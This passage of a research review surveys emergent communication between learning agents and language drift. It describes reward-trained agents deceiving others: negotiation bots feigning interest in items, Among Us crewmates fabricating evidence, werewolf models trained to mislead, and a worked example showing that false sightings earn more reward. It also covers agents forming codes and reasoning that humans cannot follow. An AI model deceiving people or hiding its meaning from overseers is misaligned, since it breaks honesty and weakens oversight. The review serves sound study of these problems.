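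‖h − ĥ‖².

The game's reward trains the listening part, which combines the agent's own view with the others' messages and picks an action. It doesn't train the choice of message, so messages are grounded in what the agent observes but are under no pressure to be useful. Two agents may use different symbols for the same thing, so each listener has to learn its partners' codes.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, two agents each saw a photograph and had to name the kind of object in the other agent's photograph. In the second, two agents had to open a red door and then a blue one on the opposite side of a grid. In the third, three agents had to reach a goal as fast as possible.

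| How the agents learned to speak | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Goal, steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Reward only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Reward plus the signalling and listening pressures of Eccles and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Reconstruction (aeComm) | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

When Lin and colleagues trained the speaker on reward as well as reconstruction, performance fell in two tasks and stayed about the same in the third. So an agent that reports whatever it sees can be a better partner than one that learns from reward what to report, at least in tasks this small. Lin and colleagues expect the method to struggle when agents need to be selective about what they report.

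The evidence that the agents listened to each other is indirect. Adding the communication channel raised the reward in the door task by 0.81, and the actions of the agent that opened the blue door became much less random once the red door was open. The doors are far apart and each agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so a message is the most likely explanation. But one agent can open both doors, and no one tested this explanation by altering a message.

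### Giving symbols a place in a space

An aeComm symbol has no relation to any other symbol. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, by Mycal Tucker and others, starts with a speaker that sends a symbol, noise that shifts every number in it, and a listener that guesses which symbol the speaker sent. The best symbols are the ones farthest apart, and one-hot vectors are a solution, when all symbols are equally common, all mistakes are equally bad, the noise is Gaussian, and there are as many symbols as there are numbers in each.

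The proof shows only that small changes to one-hot vectors make them worse. For four symbols, one for each of the scout's rooms, the set (0,0,0,0), (0,1,1,0), (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,1) is better. The squared distance between any two of these vectors is 2 or 3, while between one-hot vectors it is always 2. So the case against one-hot symbols is a little stronger than the researchers made it.

The simulations focus on what happens when the other assumptions fail. In one simulation with three symbols, confusing the first two did not reduce the reward, and giving both the same vector raised the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96. In another, the speaker used the third symbol only 0.2 per cent of the time. Placing the vectors of the two common symbols as far apart as possible, with the rare one halfway between them, raised the reward from 0.92 to 0.96. If the hunter loses little by entering room 1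 when the target is in room 2, the vectors for those rooms' symbols should be close together.

The agents learn a vector, called a prototype, for each symbol. The speaker picks from a finite list of these prototypes using the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax. In one task, a speaker had to guide a listener to one of nine landmarks that stood in three clusters, and the reward was lower the farther the listener ended up from the target. Without noise, prototypes and one-hot symbols did about equally well, with rewards of −65 and −66. With noise in the channel during training, prototypes scored −100 and one-hot symbols −132. The prototypes for landmarks in the same cluster had moved close together, so a message altered by noise usually sent the listener to a neighbouring landmark.

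In a task where targets could be anywhere, the researchers also replaced the speaker's message with a blend of two prototypes. The listener often went to a point between the places it would have gone for each prototype alone. A blend of two one-hot symbols has no such intermediate meaning. This is good evidence that the listener used a symbol's position, not just its identity.

#### New phrases and human listeners

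Tucker and others introduced English by fixing the prototypes at positions taken from word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agents played a referential game with pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and the speaker learned from 100 labelled examples which prototype went with which kind. One kind of animal and one kind of vehicle never appeared in training.

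Online workers wrote descriptions of pictures, and the listener received the embedding of a description in place of the speaker's symbol. For familiar kinds of object, the listener chose the right picture 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although it had trained on only a handful of fixed vectors. For the two unfamiliar kinds, it was right 56 per cent of the time. Agents with one-hot symbols couldn't be tested this way, because a new phrase can't be turned into one of ten one-hot vectors.

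The last experiment put people in the listener's role. The researchers trained five pairs of agents without word embeddings and plotted each pair's prototypes as points on a map. Online workers saw eight labelled points and one without a label, and had to choose which of two pictures the unlabelled point stood for. On average they were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a map made from word embeddings. They scored between 70 and 79 per cent on four of the maps, but only 49 per cent, no better than guessing, on the fifth, which came from a pair of agents that had failed to learn the game properly.

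Workers could read the distinction between animals and vehicles, but the designers had built that distinction into the task. The agents earned a reward of 0.75 for confusing two animals or two vehicles and nothing for confusing an animal with a vehicle. The two pictures shown to a worker were always one animal and one vehicle, so the worker needed only to see which group the new point was nearer to. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, report that human teammates learned agents' messages faster and better when these were prototypes than when they were one-hot symbols.

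Tucker and others later developed VQ-VIB (2022), which Gualdoni and colleagues used for naming photographs. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (2024), Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues explain that VQ-VIB trades off success in the task, simplicity and informativeness, which is how well the code can be understood outside that task. A code with all three qualities may divide up the world much as a human vocabulary does, but none of these qualities gives a particular symbol the meaning of a particular word.

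### Pulling messages towards sentences

Li and colleagues supply the words with a method called LangGround. They had agents run by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, play each task through a text interface, and recorded what every agent saw, did and told its teammates. A second OpenAI model turned each sentence into an embedding of 256 numbers. They then trained ordinary networks on the same task by reinforcement learning. These networks send latent messages, also of 256 numbers, and whenever an agent's observation and action match a record, training adds the penalty

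1 − cos(c, r), where cos(c, r) = c·r / (‖c‖ ‖r‖).

Here c is the agent's message and r is the embedding of what GPT-4 said in that situation. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To read a message, the researchers look up the recorded sentence whose embedding is closest to the message. For one group of messages, from agents at square (0, 3) that could not see the prey, this lookup gave "moving down from (0, 3)".

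Li and colleagues tested LangGround on two tasks. In Predator-Prey, three predators on a 5 × 5 grid must all reach a stationary prey within 20 steps. They either see a small area around themselves (vision 1) or are blind and notice the prey only when they stand on it (vision 0). In the rescue task, three specialists search five rooms for five bombs and defuse them with coloured wire cutters, but no specialist carries every colour. LangGround did about as well as aeComm in both versions of Predator-Prey and finished the rescue task in fewer steps than any other method tested.

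Adding a second goal to reward often slows learning. Li and colleagues suggest that it didn't here because the GPT-4 agents were competent players and often announced their next move, so imitating their sentences taught the networks what to do as well as what to say. This is plausible, so a better score under LangGround need not come from better communication.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the match with English extends to situations for which the agents had no reference sentences. On a 10 × 10 grid, the average similarity in these situations was 0.67 when the agents had references for three-quarters of all situations, and 0.30 when they had references for half. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the agents do more than memorise pairs of situations and sentences, but the agents need references for most of a task before their messages about the rest are readable.

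### Discrete symbols with English attached

LangGround's messages resemble sentences but cost far more than sentences to send. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, combine aeComm's discrete messages with LangGround's references in a method called GLC. It trains four things at once:

L = L_policy + λ_A L_align + λ_R L_recon + λ_C L_contra.

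L_policy is the usual loss for learning to act from reward. L_recon is aeComm's reconstruction error, and the message is again a short string of discrete symbols from which a decoder must reconstruct the agent's 128 features.

L_align is LangGround's cosine penalty with one change. A discrete string c has no direction to compare with a sentence, so another network, ϕ, turns it into a vector m = ϕ(c) of 256 numbers, and the penalty applies to m. The penalty applies only where the agent's observation and action match a GPT-4 record.

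L_contra is a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of messages together and pushes others apart:

L_contra = Σ_m −(1/|H(m)|) Σ_{h∈H(m)} log [exp(m·h/ρ) / Σ_z exp(m·z/ρ)].

H(m) is the set of messages that the other agents sent within five steps of m in the same episode, z runs over all the other messages in the training batch, and ρ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates similar messages from dissimilar ones. The loss is low when teammates' messages from the same few moments are more alike than messages from different episodes. Du and colleagues intend it to make agents describe the same situation in the same way, but it also pushes teammates' messages together when they are on different squares and see different things. That probably does little harm in Predator-Prey, where the most useful fact to share, the prey's location, is the same for every agent throughout the episode.

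The weight on English, λ_A, is 0.5 in Predator-Prey and 1 in the rescue task, where agents have more complicated things to tell each other. The contrastive weight, λ_C, is 0.1 in the first task and 0.5 in the second. The reconstruction weight, λ_R, rises steadily during training, from 0.01 to 0.1 in the blind version of Predator-Prey. Du and colleagues describe this as exploring first and compressing later.

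| Method | Bits per step | Steps, vision 1 | Total bits, vision 1 | Steps, blind | Steps, rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 144 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4 | 130 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 43,418 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| VQ-VIB | 58 | 7.2 | 418 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| No messages | 0 | 6.6 | 0 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

GLC finished fastest in every task. It used about 300 times fewer bits than LangGround, which sends 256 numbers of 32 bits each at every step. But most of that saving comes from using discrete symbols, and aeComm, which has no grounding in language, used slightly fewer bits in total than GLC. aeComm also finished within a fraction of a step of LangGround in every task. On a 20 × 20 grid with ten predators and four prey, GLC succeeded 72 per cent of the time, aeComm 58 and LangGround 40.

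The figure for VQ-VIB looks too high. Li and colleagues allowed it 58 symbols, and six bits are enough to identify one of them. If Du and colleagues used the same vocabulary and mistook the number of symbols for the number of bits, its total with vision 1 should be about 43 bits, the lowest of any method that sends messages. VQ-VIB would still have been slower with that vision setting than a team with no messages.

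#### What the changing weights do

Du and colleagues compared the schedule with fixed weights in the blind version. The schedule reduced the number of steps agents took from 9.62 to 8.71 and the total number of bits from 308 to 279. It also lowered BLEU, the measure of overlapping word sequences that Levy and colleagues used for translated messages, from 0.65 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Du and colleagues attribute the drop in BLEU to stronger compression.

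The messages did not get shorter, however. Both totals are exactly 32 bits times the number of steps, so the agents saved bits only by finishing in fewer steps. The fall in BLEU is also smaller than the margin of error on either figure. It isn't clear that a higher λ_R compresses anything, because compression in the information bottleneck means keeping less of what the sender saw, and penalising reconstruction errors more heavily pushes a message to keep more.

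### What the readability scores measure

Du and colleagues measure how readable the messages are in two ways. Similarity is the cosine between a message's vector and the embedding of the reference sentence for that situation. For BLEU, they find the recorded sentence closest to the message and compare its wording with the reference. In the blind version, they report scores of 0.87 on similarity and 0.65 on BLEU for GLC, and 0.82 and 0.52 for LangGround. Li and colleagues had earlier reported LangGround's scores as 0.82 and 0.52 for vision 1 and 0.81 and 0.45 for the blind version, and Du and colleagues list these two pairs the other way round. If they took the figures from the earlier work and swapped the rows, GLC's lead in the blind version is larger than they say.

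A high score on these measures doesn't guarantee that the sentence is right. Suppose the reference is "The target is in room 2" and the closest recorded sentence is "The target is in room 3". Ordinary BLEU, which counts matching sequences of one to four words, gives this sentence 0.76, well above GLC's average, although it would send the hunter to the wrong room. The correct sentence "Room 2 holds the target" gets 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

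Similarly, in the LangGround results, when the prey was at (1, 1), a location where the agents had never seen it during training, their messages had an average similarity of 0.81 to the references. But the sample sentence that Li and colleagues print puts the prey at (1, 0). For prey at (3, 3), the sample names the right square, yet the average similarity was slightly lower, at 0.78. Because the task depends on the coordinates, it would be more useful to report how often the sentence names the correct square than to report average similarity.

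The references are a limited standard for what a sender believes, because training looks them up by the agent's current observation and action. Two blind predators that make the same move on the same square get their references from the same records, even if one has just learned from a teammate where the prey is and the other doesn't know. Their beliefs differ, but the alignment loss doesn't push their messages apart. Li and colleagues suggest querying a language model during training, partly to capture beliefs and intentions.

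GPT-4's sentences can also be wrong. In one exchange from the rescue task, an agent told its team that it was moving to Room 5 to help with a bomb, but the game blocked the move because Room 5 was not next to the agent's current room. A network that learned to reproduce such a message perfectly would score 1 on similarity but still mislead its teammates.

### Whether receivers act on the English meaning

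Du and colleagues attribute GLC's speed to messages that are "semantically grounded and mutually consistent". Their ablation, which removed one component at a time, partly tests this explanation. The results for the blind version are below.

| Version of GLC | Steps | Similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.13 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Without the alignment loss | 10.87 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Without the autoencoder | 11.02 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
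| Without the contrastive loss | 11.26 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

Without the alignment loss, the messages had almost nothing in common with the English reference sentences, but the agents took fewer than two extra steps. A team with no messages took 19.8 steps in the main comparison, so the agents trained without the alignment loss kept about five-sixths of the benefit of communicating. Removing the contrastive loss slowed the agents more but left the messages nearly as readable as before.

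This doesn't prove that receivers in the complete version ignore the English meaning, because the agents in each row learned a different code. But the design gives them no particular reason to use it. A GLC receiver processes the discrete symbols with its own message encoder and never receives m, the vector that training pulls towards a sentence. The network ϕ is in effect a dictionary that someone outside the team can use to look up a symbol. The alignment loss still influences which situations share a symbol, since its gradient reaches the sender, but the receiver could interpret a symbol differently from the dictionary without either loss penalizing the mismatch. In LangGround, the receivers do get the aligned vectors, averaged over the team, and can respond to any feature of them.

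For example, suppose ϕ places the scout's symbol c close to "the target is in room 3", while the hunter has learned from reward to go to room 2 when it receives c. The team scores perfectly, but a person who reads the translation of c gets a fluent English sentence that names the wrong room.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Du and colleagues altered a message between their trained agents and recorded what the receiver did. An experimenter could do this simply by swapping messages. In a round with the prey at (3, 1), they could substitute a message that the same sender produced when the prey was at (0, 4) and see where the teammates go, or compute CIC over a set of such messages. Mistranslated messages would be the most informative. Suppose a message that the sender uses for prey at (1, 1) is translated into English as (1, 0). If the receivers go to (1, 1), they are following the code, and the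 error is only in the translation.

Tucker and others came closer to such a test when they gave listeners phrases written by people. The listener in that game sees two pictures and can identify the target only from the message, so a score of 70 per cent, where chance is 50, means that it used the phrase. It scored only 56 per cent on objects it had never seen, which suggests that it could distinguish little more than an animal from a vehicle.

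*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence with English words. Its agents, called LAMARL, send messages such as "Prey North" from a very small vocabulary. During training, a fixed set of rules supplies the correct description of each observation. The agents learn to produce these descriptions and match them to observations while they learn the task from reward. After training, the researchers put agents in an empty grid and inserted messages announcing a prey to the north, south, east or west. The agents became more likely to move in the direction named, though the effect was less clear for "west" because they already tended to go left without a message.

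No prey was there to attract the receivers, so the words caused the change. The experiment doesn't show whether "north" works as a report or as an order, the same ambiguity that Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky found in their symbols. It does show that receivers respond to words according to their ordinary meaning after training to both understand and produce descriptions.

The same work gives another reason not to judge messages by the team's score. Agents that learned to describe their observations in words, but had no channel for sending them, still did better than agents with neither language training nor a channel. Learning the descriptions evidently helped the networks pick out what mattered in their surroundings. Any method that adds language to training may get this benefit, and it could account for part of GLC's 1.7-step advantage over the version without the alignment loss.

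### Unfamiliar partners

A partner that has never trained with the agents can't have learned their private code, so success with one would suggest that the public meaning of the messages helps the team cooperate. Li and colleagues put two trained agents in a team with one GPT-4 agent, and Du and colleagues repeated the experiment. The GPT-4 agent reads the recorded sentence closest to each message, and the trained agents receive the embedding of its reply. Du and colleagues report these average numbers of steps.

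| Team | Vision 1 | Blind | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GLC agents and GPT-4 | 7.9 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two aeComm agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Two agents without messages and GPT-4 | 10.7 | 20.2 | 31.2 |
| GLC agents only | 3.6 | 7.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4 agents only | 6.8 | 11.5 | 16.0 |

The ranking in Predator-Prey is what we would expect if the English helps, but each team played only 24 episodes and the results varied a lot. If the episodes are independent, GLC's lead over aeComm is about 1.5 standard errors with vision 1 and nearly 3 in the blind version, while LangGround's lead is 1.0 with vision 1 and 1.6 in the blind version. Only GLC's lead in the blind version is reasonably secure. In the rescue task, the aeComm agents did better with GPT-4 than the LangGround agents, even though GPT-4 had no way to understand the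 aeComm agents' messages.

GPT-4 is also a more familiar partner for the LangGround and GLC agents than it seems. They learned from sentences it wrote and, according to Li and colleagues, picked up some of its way of playing. They may coordinate with it partly because they move as it would. Pairing them with a person or a different language model would be a harder test.

Even a large and secure advantage would not show whether GPT-4 understood the trained agents, they understood GPT-4, or both. GPT-4 reads English well, so it can benefit from a sentence such as "converging on prey location at (1, 3)" even if the trained agents understand none of its replies. In GLC, it is not obvious how the agents could understand them, since their receivers learned to read discrete symbols and GPT-4's replies reach them as continuous vectors. Blocking messages in one direction at a time would separate the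 two effects, as would replacing GPT-4's replies to the trained agents with sentences it wrote in other episodes.

Toquebiau and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners, without using a language model, by mixing agents from separately trained teams of four on an 18 × 18 grid. Each mixture played 25,000 episodes. All the agents that communicated did worse with unfamiliar partners. Performance fell about as much for agents trained with a version of LangGround's penalty as for agents whose messages had no grounding, even though the penalty had pulled messages towards the same descriptions in separate training runs. In Toquebiau and colleagues' own method, LAMARL, agents exchange the words themselves. Their performance fell only moderately, and they had the highest success rate in every mixture.

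## Experiments that start from human language and reward success

Most of the agents described so far learned to communicate from scratch, and any English they used was taught through an extra training loss. Another approach takes networks that learned English from human text and trains them to succeed at a task. During this training, the agents' words often lose their ordinary meaning or grammar, which researchers call language drift.

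Drift is possible because the reward constrains only what the partner does. Suppose the scout sees a target at the north or south end of a building and writes "north" or "south", and the hunter goes to the end named. The reward depends on where the target is and where the hunter goes, not on the word, so if the scout swaps the two words and the hunter swaps its responses, the hunter still reaches the right end every time. In the same way, all 24 signalling systems in Lewis's game with four rooms worked equally well. The change in the scout's code shows up only in a comparison with English, and a message swap would not reveal it because the hunter still acts on every word.

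Neither agent can make this change alone. If the scout writes "north" for the south end while the hunter still reads it as English, they lose reward. But a word's meaning can change without any loss of reward if the word first falls out of use. If the scout starts writing "top" for the north end, the hunter's response to "north" no longer affects the reward, so that response can change as training adjusts the hunter's weights for other reasons. Once the hunter responds to "north" by going south, the scout can use the word for the south end.

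### The negotiation agents of 2017

The best-known case of drift comes from a Facebook experiment, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each agent received its own point values for the items, up to a total of 10, but not its partner's. If the two failed to agree, both scored 0. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then practised for reward.

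The Facebook researchers treated drift from English as a problem to avoid during training. The language diverged when they updated both agents, so they kept the partner fixed and updated only one. They also added a round of imitating human dialogues after every four reward updates. The agents trained this way later negotiated with people, few of whom seemed to notice that they were talking to a machine. Facebook did not shut the agents down for inventing a secret language, as a popular story claims.

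Reward training raised an agent's average score against the imitation-only model from 5.4 to 7.1. But its average score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because only 67.3 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, down from 76.5 per cent. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly a model predicts them, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this increase may partly reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English.

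The agents wrote fluent English, but they sometimes used it for its effect on the partner rather than to say what they wanted or intended. Some pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could "compromise" later by giving it up. The agents that combined reward training with planning ahead also tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. The researchers suggest that these agents had learned from human dialogues that few people keep bargaining after such an opening.

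### Translating through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure drift exactly. A sender reads a French sentence and writes an English one, and a receiver translates the English into German. The sender's reward is the logarithm of the probability the receiver gives the correct German sentence. Both agents had learned to translate using a collection of talks, while the game used picture captions. The researchers had the correct English captions but used them only to score the messages.

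Training both agents on the task raised the BLEU score of the receiver's German from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered the score of the sender's English from 27.18 to 12.38. One sender translated the French for "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" as "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The receiver still correctly began its sentence with the German for "an older man".

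Another sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development sentences whose English reference contained "child", and the receiver translated it as the German word for "child". No training text connected the two words. "Punk" is presumably rare in captions, which would have made it available for a new meaning.

The drift itself brought little benefit. When Lee and colleagues froze the sender and trained only the receiver, the German score rose to 22.37, achieving about three-quarters of the full gain, and the English did not change. They also tried two additions to the sender's reward. A language model scored how probable the message was as English, and an image-retrieval model scored how well the message matched the picture the caption described, which they call visual grounding.

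| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With visual grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With a language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The language model in this table was trained on encyclopaedia text. Combining grounding with a language model trained on captions brought the English score to 26.24, close to its starting value. With both additions, the researchers saw no further cases like "punk".

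These remedies also improved the task score, so their drawback is the extra data and models they need. The comparison somewhat overstates their benefit, because the agents had moved from talks to captions, and a model of captions can help the sender learn the new style as well as keep its old English. The image-retrieval model was trained on Flickr30k, the collection of captioned photographs on which the game's own data set is based.

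### Drift in form, in meaning and in use

BLEU lumps together a message with bad grammar and one with the wrong meaning. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separate three kinds of drift:

- Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. They measure it by the probability that a general language model gives to the message.
- Semantic drift is a loss of the literal connection between the message and the picture, as when a speaker wrote "tree" for the ground. They measure it by the probability that a captioning model gives to the message for that picture.
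- Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the trained partner interprets a message and how a person does. They measure it by how much more often the partner picks the right picture.

The speaker learned to caption cartoon scenes, then described a target scene to a listener that had to tell it apart from a similar one. For the harder pairs of pictures, the table shows how often the listener trained with each speaker chose correctly, and how often people did.

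| Speaker | Trained partner | People |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Then trained on reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reward and captioning together | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Fixed captions, reward trains the choice among them | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| The same, choosing with a model of the listener | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| No English, reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 |

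The speaker whose partner understood it best was useless to people. Training on both reward and captioning raised the partner's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.94 but lowered human accuracy from 0.78 to 0.71. With reward alone, the log probability of a message as English fell from about −9 to −442, and one message was "it is camping" followed by "camping" repeated.

The last two English-speaking methods keep the captioning network fixed. It proposes 20 captions, and reward trains a separate part of the speaker to choose one. People did best with the version that predicts how a listener will react to each caption. The speaker can only use captions the network proposes, which Lazaridou and colleagues expect to be a serious limit with more general language models.

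Pragmatic drift also occurred in an experiment where the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the partner identified the target 88 per cent of the time and people did so 92 per cent of the time. When reward also trained the networks that both agents used to process the pictures, the partner's accuracy rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent.

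In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only have guessed which one was meant, yet the listener picked the right one. The two agents had evidently agreed on some further meaning. The researchers suggest it could have been that the hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker. This is the clearest evidence so far that a receiver can act on something other than the human meanings of a sender's words, even when the words are tied to those meanings.

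### Human data, fixed partners and imitation

Mixing human examples with practice for reward is a remedy that needs no pictures. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) call this supervised self-play and compare ways of ordering the two in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. Agents did better when they learned from human examples first than when they invented a code and corrected it afterwards. In a small game with ten words, agents that began with examples for some of the words used practice to give the other words separate meanings. Agents that began with practice already had a complete code, and correcting part of it left them with several words for the same thing.

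In a game with photographs and English captions, agents trained on one block of human examples and then one block of practice did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Each round of practice usually lowered the agents' score with English, and the next round of human examples more than made up for it. Freezing the speaker some of the time helped a little more. Alternating therefore slows drift by repeatedly undoing it, and it depends on human data that fit the task.

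Lazaridou and colleagues got mixed results when they retrained four of their speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. People's accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.75 with the penalised speaker and from 0.81 to 0.86 with a speaker that chose among captions, but it fell from 0.71 to 0.68 with the speaker that trained on reward and captioning together. A speaker and a fixed listener cannot develop a new convention together, but the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's mistakes.

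Seeded iterated learning, which Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, introduced, needs human data only at the start. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task reward for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher produce messages for many situations.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
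5. Train the receiver to understand the new student.

Seeded iterated learning comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A student with little time to learn picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so new and inconsistent usages tend to disappear. The researchers tested the method on objects with five properties of five values each, where the correct language had one word per value. The agents started with about 65 per cent of the words right. Ordinary reward training and supervised self-play both improved the task and language scores, but the language score lagged behind the task score. Seeded iterated learning did better than either method on both scores.

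That result also shows that reward does not always damage a language. These agents had learned the language imperfectly, and practice helped them fill in what was missing. However, the imitation step does not test whether messages still follow ordinary English. If "north" and "south" are consistently swapped, a student can learn the swapped meanings as easily as the usual ones, so the method should work better against irregular drift than against a regular change of meaning.

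In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues report that supervised self-play can collapse late in training, while agents trained by seeded iterated learning assign a lower probability to human text. Combining the two methods reduced both problems in the translation game.

### Rewarding a change in belief

A designer can also reward messages for how they change the listener's beliefs, rather than for whether the team wins. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss it in short written messages and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting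 the imposter.

Every player is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before the discussion and after each message, the game asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. These polls don't affect the game, but they give a direct measure of belief, separate from the final vote. The listening loss for a crewmate is

L = −log π(q | τ),

where q is the true imposter, τ is everything the crewmate has seen and read, and π is the probability it gives to q. This trains crewmates to draw the right conclusion from observations and messages. The speaking reward for a message is

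r = B_after − B_before,

where B is the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the true imposter. A message earns a positive reward if it moves the group towards the truth. This is an important difference from the influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues, which pays for any reaction.

The untrained model won less than 20 per cent of games. Models trained with the full method won about twice as often as models trained on the game's reward alone. Most of that improvement came from the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Crewmates still won 51 to 56 per cent of games when trained against imposters that also learned to mislead them.

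Drift appeared here too. Every model trained by reinforcement learning was penalized for moving away from the original language model. When the penalty was too weak, the models soon produced random tokens in discussions and stopped improving. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes converged on saying nothing, so that only the imposter spoke and everyone voted it out. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that accounted for it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen, since the others could not rely on a convention that it had never learned.

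#### Whether moving a belief informs it

Crewmates often made up evidence to persuade the others to eject the right player. The speaking reward allows this because it compares the listeners' beliefs with the truth, not with what the speaker saw or believes.

Rewarding success can even favour fabricated reports. Suppose the scout gives room 2 a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three rooms 0.1, and earns the increase in the hunter's probability for the true room, which starts at 0.25. If the scout writes "probably room 2" and the hunter adopts its belief, the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) − 0.25 = 0.27. If it writes "I saw the target in room 2" and the hunter is convinced, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. The false report earns more because the reward rises in direct proportion to the hunter's probability for the true room, so the scout does best by making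 the hunter as certain as possible of the most likely room. A logarithmic score, like the one Rita and colleagues used, would penalise false certainty so heavily when the scout was wrong that the honest report would do best.

The logarithmic listening loss works against the exaggeration. A hunter that keeps learning will find that the scout's "sightings" are right only 70 per cent of the time and will lower its confidence to match, so the scout then gains nothing by exaggerating. But "I saw it" has come to mean "I think so", which is semantic drift even though the message is still good English. A person who reads the message would be misled, although the hunter's belief is now accurate.

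The polls also don't show which part of a message influenced the other players. Sarkar and colleagues found that simply naming a player made the others more likely to vote against that player, so an accusation with invented evidence might work no better than the name alone.

Agents can also learn to mislead others. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, gave separate rewards for reading other players and for influencing them. In one task, a model that knew who the werewolf was had to get the others to vote against an innocent player. All five models they trained improved at this, with gains ranging from slight to large.

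In another experiment, which involved no training, Zhang and colleagues told models on the good side to infer the other players' roles, to plan how to influence those players, or to do both. With one small model, Qwen3-4B, planning influence alone cut the win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, while doing both raised it to 34. They explain that better persuasion can spread a mistaken suspicion through the group. Rewarding persuasion does not ensure that the speaker has something true to convey or that the listener can tell how well supported it is, and persuasion informs the listener only when both conditions hold.

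### Drift in current language models

Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and training that rewards only the answer leaves the reasoning as unconstrained as the scout's choice of words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, made this precise. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

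where x is a prompt and P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that human language would give. They prove that training on correct answers alone puts no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed set of example texts does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

That last theorem is weaker than it sounds. Its definition of drift counts the answer as well as the reasoning, and a model earns the highest reward only by putting all its probability on the most likely answer. A model that reasoned in ordinary English would therefore still drift without limit as it became more certain of the right answer. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people cannot solve, human-like reasoning followed by correct answers would no longer have its ordinary meaning. The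 theorem also describes the best possible model rather than the models that training produces. In the translation game, constraints on the English improved the task score.

They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, and asked other models to guess the answer from it without seeing the question. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after training on examples. Separately trained copies of the same model also had more trouble following one another after reward training. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and other models could follow its reasoning almost equally well after either kind of training. This suggests that drift is worst when a model has to learn something new, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

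These models reasoned alone, so the results apply to messages between agents only by analogy. When agents train together, the receiver can change too. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that joint training may reshape the agents' internal representations as well as their messages, as happened in earlier communication games, where partners came to represent more strongly the features their code distinguished.

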